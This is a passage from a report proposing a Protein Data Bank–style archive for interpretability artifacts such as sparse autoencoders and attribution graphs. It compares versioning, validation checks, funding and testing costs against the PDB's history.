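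A company may also withdraw a language model after researchers have published artifacts based on it. The archive should then note on their entries that nobody can currently repeat the analysis, and give the date of the last successful rebuild. It shouldn't mark the artifacts as obsolete, because the withdrawal doesn't make them wrong. For open-weight models, the archive could prevent the problem by keeping its own copy of the weights where the licence allows.

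### What the hosting sites do now

Hugging Face already provides much of what is needed to track versions. It stores repositories using Git, a system that programmers use to track changes, so every upload has its own hash, which users can specify to get the files exactly as they were at that point. Users who don't specify a version normally get the latest files. A repository's owner can delete it or erase its history. However, Hugging Face offers DOIs, permanent identifiers like those of journal articles, and once a repository has one, its owner has to ask Hugging Face's staff before deleting or renaming it.

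Neuronpedia makes changes harder to track. An identifier such as GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB contains no version number, so readers couldn't tell from a link whether it led to the original SAE or a corrected one. Uploaders can also keep the details of their features on their own servers, where they can change or delete those details without leaving a trace on Neuronpedia.

Most of the PDB's system would therefore be easy to copy. An archive could assign permanent identifiers, require a reason for every change and store the exact Hugging Face version of each file, with a backup. The dependency links need new work, but software that generates a graph already has to specify which transcoders to load, so it could write the links automatically.

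The ban on removing public files is harder to adopt in full. A protein structure contains no private information, but the passages that activate a feature come from web pages and conversations, and may include names, addresses or text that the depositor had no right to publish. The archive would sometimes have to delete such material permanently, but it could keep the identifier, the reason for the deletion and the links to every graph that used the entry.

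## Choosing the checks and paying for the archive

An archive that scores every entry needs money to run the tests, and it needs depositors who accept the results. The PDB relied on panels of outside experts to choose its tests, and governments have paid for most of the work. Interpretability has no such panel, and its repositories run on grants and donations.

### How the PDB's checks gained authority

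Crystallographers had software for checking structures long before the PDB produced its reports. PROCHECK, the first widely used program, appeared in 1993. But using these tools was optional, and *The role of structural bioinformatics resources* notes that serious errors in published structures kept coming to light. According to Berman and colleagues, the 2008 requirement to deposit structure factors and suspicions about fraudulent entries led the wwPDB to convene a task force on X-ray structures.

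The task force met near Cambridge, England, in April 2008. Seventeen people wrote its report, including the inventor of Rfree and one of MolProbity's developers. Some were therefore recommending their own tools, but the group accepted any other program that used the same algorithm and passed thorough testing.

The task force ran its candidate checks on the whole archive, which then held about 70,000 structures. It preferred measures with a long record. For example, Read and colleagues chose RSR over a correlation measure mainly because crystallographers had more experience with it. They recommended no check for metal ions because they knew of no convenient tool, and they asked the wwPDB to add a check when a tool became available.

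Turning the recommendations into software took several more years. *Implementing an X-ray validation pipeline for the Protein Data Bank* (Gore, Velankar and Kleywegt, 2012) describes the work for X-ray structures. The dates for the reports come from EMBL-EBI's *Overview of PDB Validation Reports published in Structure* and *The RCSB protein data bank*.

| Method | Task force convened | Recommendations published | Reports sent to depositors | Reports public |
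|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 2008 | 2011 | 2013 | 2014 |
| NMR | 2009 | 2013 | Early 2016 | By May 2016 |
| Cryo-EM | 2010 | 2012 | Early 2016 | By May 2016 |

The PDB began accepting structures before these standards existed. It took its first electron microscopy structure in 1990, two decades before the cryo-EM task force met.

### Calibrating the checks

The task force also had far more structures to learn from than PROCHECK's developers did. In the early 1990s the archive held about 1,000 structures, and the developers had to include every entry, good or bad, to collect 100,000 amino acids for PROCHECK's Ramachandran plot. By 2011, Read and colleagues could draw the main plot from 582,000 amino acids in 4,400 carefully selected files.

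These numbers matter because the boundary for an outlier leaves out only one amino acid in 2,000. A sample of 100,000 would have about 50 amino acids beyond that boundary, compared with about 290 in the larger sample, and errors in poor structures could easily outnumber those 50. The new plot showed that some regions PROCHECK had disallowed were acceptable, and that some it had allowed were not. Still, Read and colleagues say PROCHECK had an important effect on the quality of later structures, so a check can be useful before its limits are quite right.

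With perhaps 3,000 dictionaries at most on Neuronpedia, interpretability is somewhere near crystallography in the early 1990s.

### What the PDB costs to run

The wwPDB divides deposits among its centres by the depositor's location. This table combines the wwPDB's regional assignments for 2026 with the funders that Berman and Burley list for each centre in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*.

| Centre | Deposits from | Main funders |
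|---|---|---|
| RCSB PDB (United States) | The Americas | National Science Foundation, NIH, Department of Energy |
| PDBe (Europe) | Africa and Europe, except Russia and Belarus | EMBL-EBI, the Wellcome Trust, two British research councils, the European Union |
| PDBj (Japan) | Asia except China, Oceania, Russia and Belarus | Two Japanese government agencies |
| PDBc (China) | China | The Chinese Academy of Sciences, its Shanghai Advanced Research Institute and ShanghaiTech University |

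The US centre handles more than 40% of deposits, and *Protein Data Bank Japan* puts the Japanese centre's share at about 22%. Worldwide, about 20 biocurators processed the 20,974 structures deposited in 2025, or roughly 1,050 each, up from nearly 700 each in 2016. They also answer depositors' questions, and *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US centre alone received about 19,000 messages from depositors in 2025. That centre now has a chatbot that uses the wwPDB's documentation to answer common questions.

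Berman and Burley break down the US centre's federal funding for 2023:

| Work | Budget | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and curating deposits | $2.8 million | $420 per structure |
| Preserving the archive | $2.2 million | $10 per structure per year |
| Distributing the data | $2.5 million | 30 cents per visitor's internet address |

If the other centres spent as much per deposit, checking and curating all 17,063 structures deposited that year cost about $7.2 million.

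Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed* reports $49.4 million in federal funding for the US centre through 2028, up 44% from $34.3 million for 2019–2023. But Chithari and colleagues write that federal funding isn't keeping up with inflation. Both may be true if the yearly payments stay flat within each grant while prices rise. Deposits also grew by 23% between 2023 and 2025.

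Having several funders provides some protection. *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource* explains that reviewers reassess each centre every three to five years, on different schedules, so the centres are unlikely to lose all their money at once. But every centre has to keep reapplying. wwPDB (2016) argued that funders should instead set aside a fixed percentage of research spending for archives. It put the cost of archiving structures at 1–2% of the cost of producing them.

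### What the archive is worth

The most common estimate of the PDB's value is the cost of determining every structure again. In 2016, wwPDB assumed $100,000 per structure and arrived at $12 billion. Berman and Burley give about $21 billion for the 214,070 structures held in 2023, or almost the same cost per structure. By 2025 the figure was above $23 billion, according to *A new chapter for RCSB Protein Data Bank Molecule of the Month*. The estimate has therefore risen mainly because the archive has grown.

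This method probably overstates the value. It assigns the same $100,000 value to a landmark structure, a fabricated one and the fiftieth version of a familiar enzyme, although nobody would pay to redo all three. It also counts the whole cost of the experiments as value created by the archive, even though many of the results would have survived elsewhere. The people making these estimates run the archive, so they have an interest in a large number.

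Usage figures have a similar problem. People and programs accessed PDB data more than 4.7 billion times in 2025, but many downloads are bulk copies. *RCSB Protein Data Bank* (Burley, Berman and colleagues, 2017) attributes 366 million of the 591 million downloads in 2016 to the file servers that organisations use to copy the archive.

Berman and Burley have better evidence of the archive's value to crystallographers. More than 90% of new X-ray structures now get their phases from an earlier PDB structure or a predicted one. The archive also supplied the training data for AlphaFold2, the protein structure predictor whose developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The archive could be worth far less than $21 billion and still justify its budget. At $100,000 per structure, saving researchers from repeating 75 structures a year would offset the US centre's 2023 costs.

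### Who pays for interpretability repositories

Johnny Lin still runs Neuronpedia. The site lists Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters but doesn't give amounts. An early grant from the Long Term Future Fund covered one year, with Lin working full-time and Joseph Bloom advising.

The training library SAELens is part of the same organisation. Decode accepts public donations for both projects and releases its code and data under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse them. If the money runs out, another group could keep the projects going, but only if that group has a recent copy and can afford to run it. An archive should arrange from the start for a second organisation to keep a full copy.

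Funding from AI companies also creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic supports Neuronpedia and publishes artifacts there, so an archive with the same funding would score its funder's work. Publishing the test code and the results would let outsiders check for favourable treatment.

### A rough budget for testing dictionaries

Checking a single dictionary would take little computing time. SAEBench takes about two hours on a consumer graphics card for an SAE on a small language model. A large release might contain 2,000 dictionaries spread evenly across the five sizes of Gemma 3. Those models average 8.9 billion parameters, about 3.4 times as many as Gemma-2-2B. If the time grows in proportion, each dictionary would take about seven hours on average.

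The other assumptions are that a consumer card rents for $0.50 an hour and a data-centre card for $2.50, and that a language model judges 1,000 explanations per dictionary, using 4,000 tokens for each at $0.50 per million tokens.

| | One dictionary, small model | Release of 2,000 dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards | 2 × $0.50 = $1 | 2,000 × 7 × $2.50 = $35,000 |
| Judge | $2 | $4,000 |
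| Total | $3 | $39,000 |

The true cost could easily be several times higher or lower, since a data-centre card is faster than a consumer card and some tests may not slow down in proportion to model size. The archive could save money by running only the fit measures on every dictionary, which would cost about $2,500. Random baselines would add about $30 each, or $4,500 for three baselines in each of 50 common configurations.

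Staff would cost much more. Three people at $200,000 each, including overheads, come to $600,000 a year. If each dictionary cost as much to curate as the PDB spends on each structure, curating the 2,000 dictionaries would cost $840,000. It should cost less, because dictionaries in one release share most of their settings. A curator could review the common record once and use software to look for exceptions.

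The wwPDB's suggestion of 1–2% may be too low for interpretability, because some artifacts cost very little to make. An SAE that takes 12 hours to train on a data-centre GPU costs about $30 in computing, so a $3 test adds 10%. Testing an attribution graph can take far longer than generating it. Including researchers' salaries would lower these percentages, but an archive would still have to reserve its expensive tests for the artifacts that people rely on.

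### Whether to set standards now

The best reason to start soon is that some information can't be recovered later. If nobody records which version of a language model a dictionary belongs to, it may be impossible to run a better test on that dictionary in 2030. Experts also need a large collection of scores before they can choose good measures, so somebody has to start collecting them. PROCHECK improved protein structures even though it drew on only about 1,000 entries.

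But a standard can also reward the wrong things. An archive that ranked SAEs by variance explained would have made Matryoshka SAEs look worse than earlier SAEs. An archive that had adopted SCR and TPP would have had to withdraw those metrics after Chanin's audit.

The artifacts are changing too. In 2026 Neuronpedia added natural language autoencoders, a "Jacobian lens" from Anthropic researchers, and an "ICA lens". ICA, or independent component analysis, is an older statistical method for separating mixed signals into components that are as independent as possible. If it keeps as many components as there are activations, it can reconstruct them perfectly, so variance explained would be 1 for every entry. A natural language autoencoder has no features to count. Requiring the standard SAE scores for every deposit would exclude some of these artifacts and produce meaningless scores for others.

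Crystallographers' experience suggests that file formats are harder to change than tests. The wwPDB can replace a measure and recalculate every report at once. The PDB's new managers adopted a replacement for its punched-card format in 1999, but the developers of crystallographic software didn't agree to use it until 2011. An interpretability archive should therefore take more care over its record format than over its first set of scores, and make the format easy to extend.

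The case for standardizing records now is much stronger than the case for standardizing scores. Records of the language model, software and data will remain useful whichever methods researchers keep using. Scores can be experimental at first, with a date and a version number.

### Where a small team could start

A small team could begin with Gemma-2-2B, which takes little compute to run and already has many public dictionaries, several sets of transcoders and thousands of graphs.

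| Stage | What the team does | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Gives existing dictionaries and graphs permanent identifiers, and stores their hashes, versions and dependency links | Researchers outside the team cite the identifiers |
| Trial scores | Measures fit and explanation accuracy for dictionaries, rebuilds graphs, and publishes the results as provisional | Repeated tests agree, and about 200 comparable dictionaries have scores |
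| Expert review | Gives all the scores to a panel that includes the tests' developers and their critics | The panel publishes its recommendations |
| Official reports | Adds ranks where there are enough entries, and offers reports to conferences | The panel reviews the measures every year |

A repository could accept new kinds of artifact at the first stage before suitable tests exist, as the PDB did with electron microscopy structures. The panel should include people who doubt that SAEs work, because developers may be slow to notice faults in their own tests.

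Two people could probably complete the first stage and begin the second within a year, for about $400,000 at the salaries assumed above. Running SAEBench on the first 200 dictionaries would add about $600.
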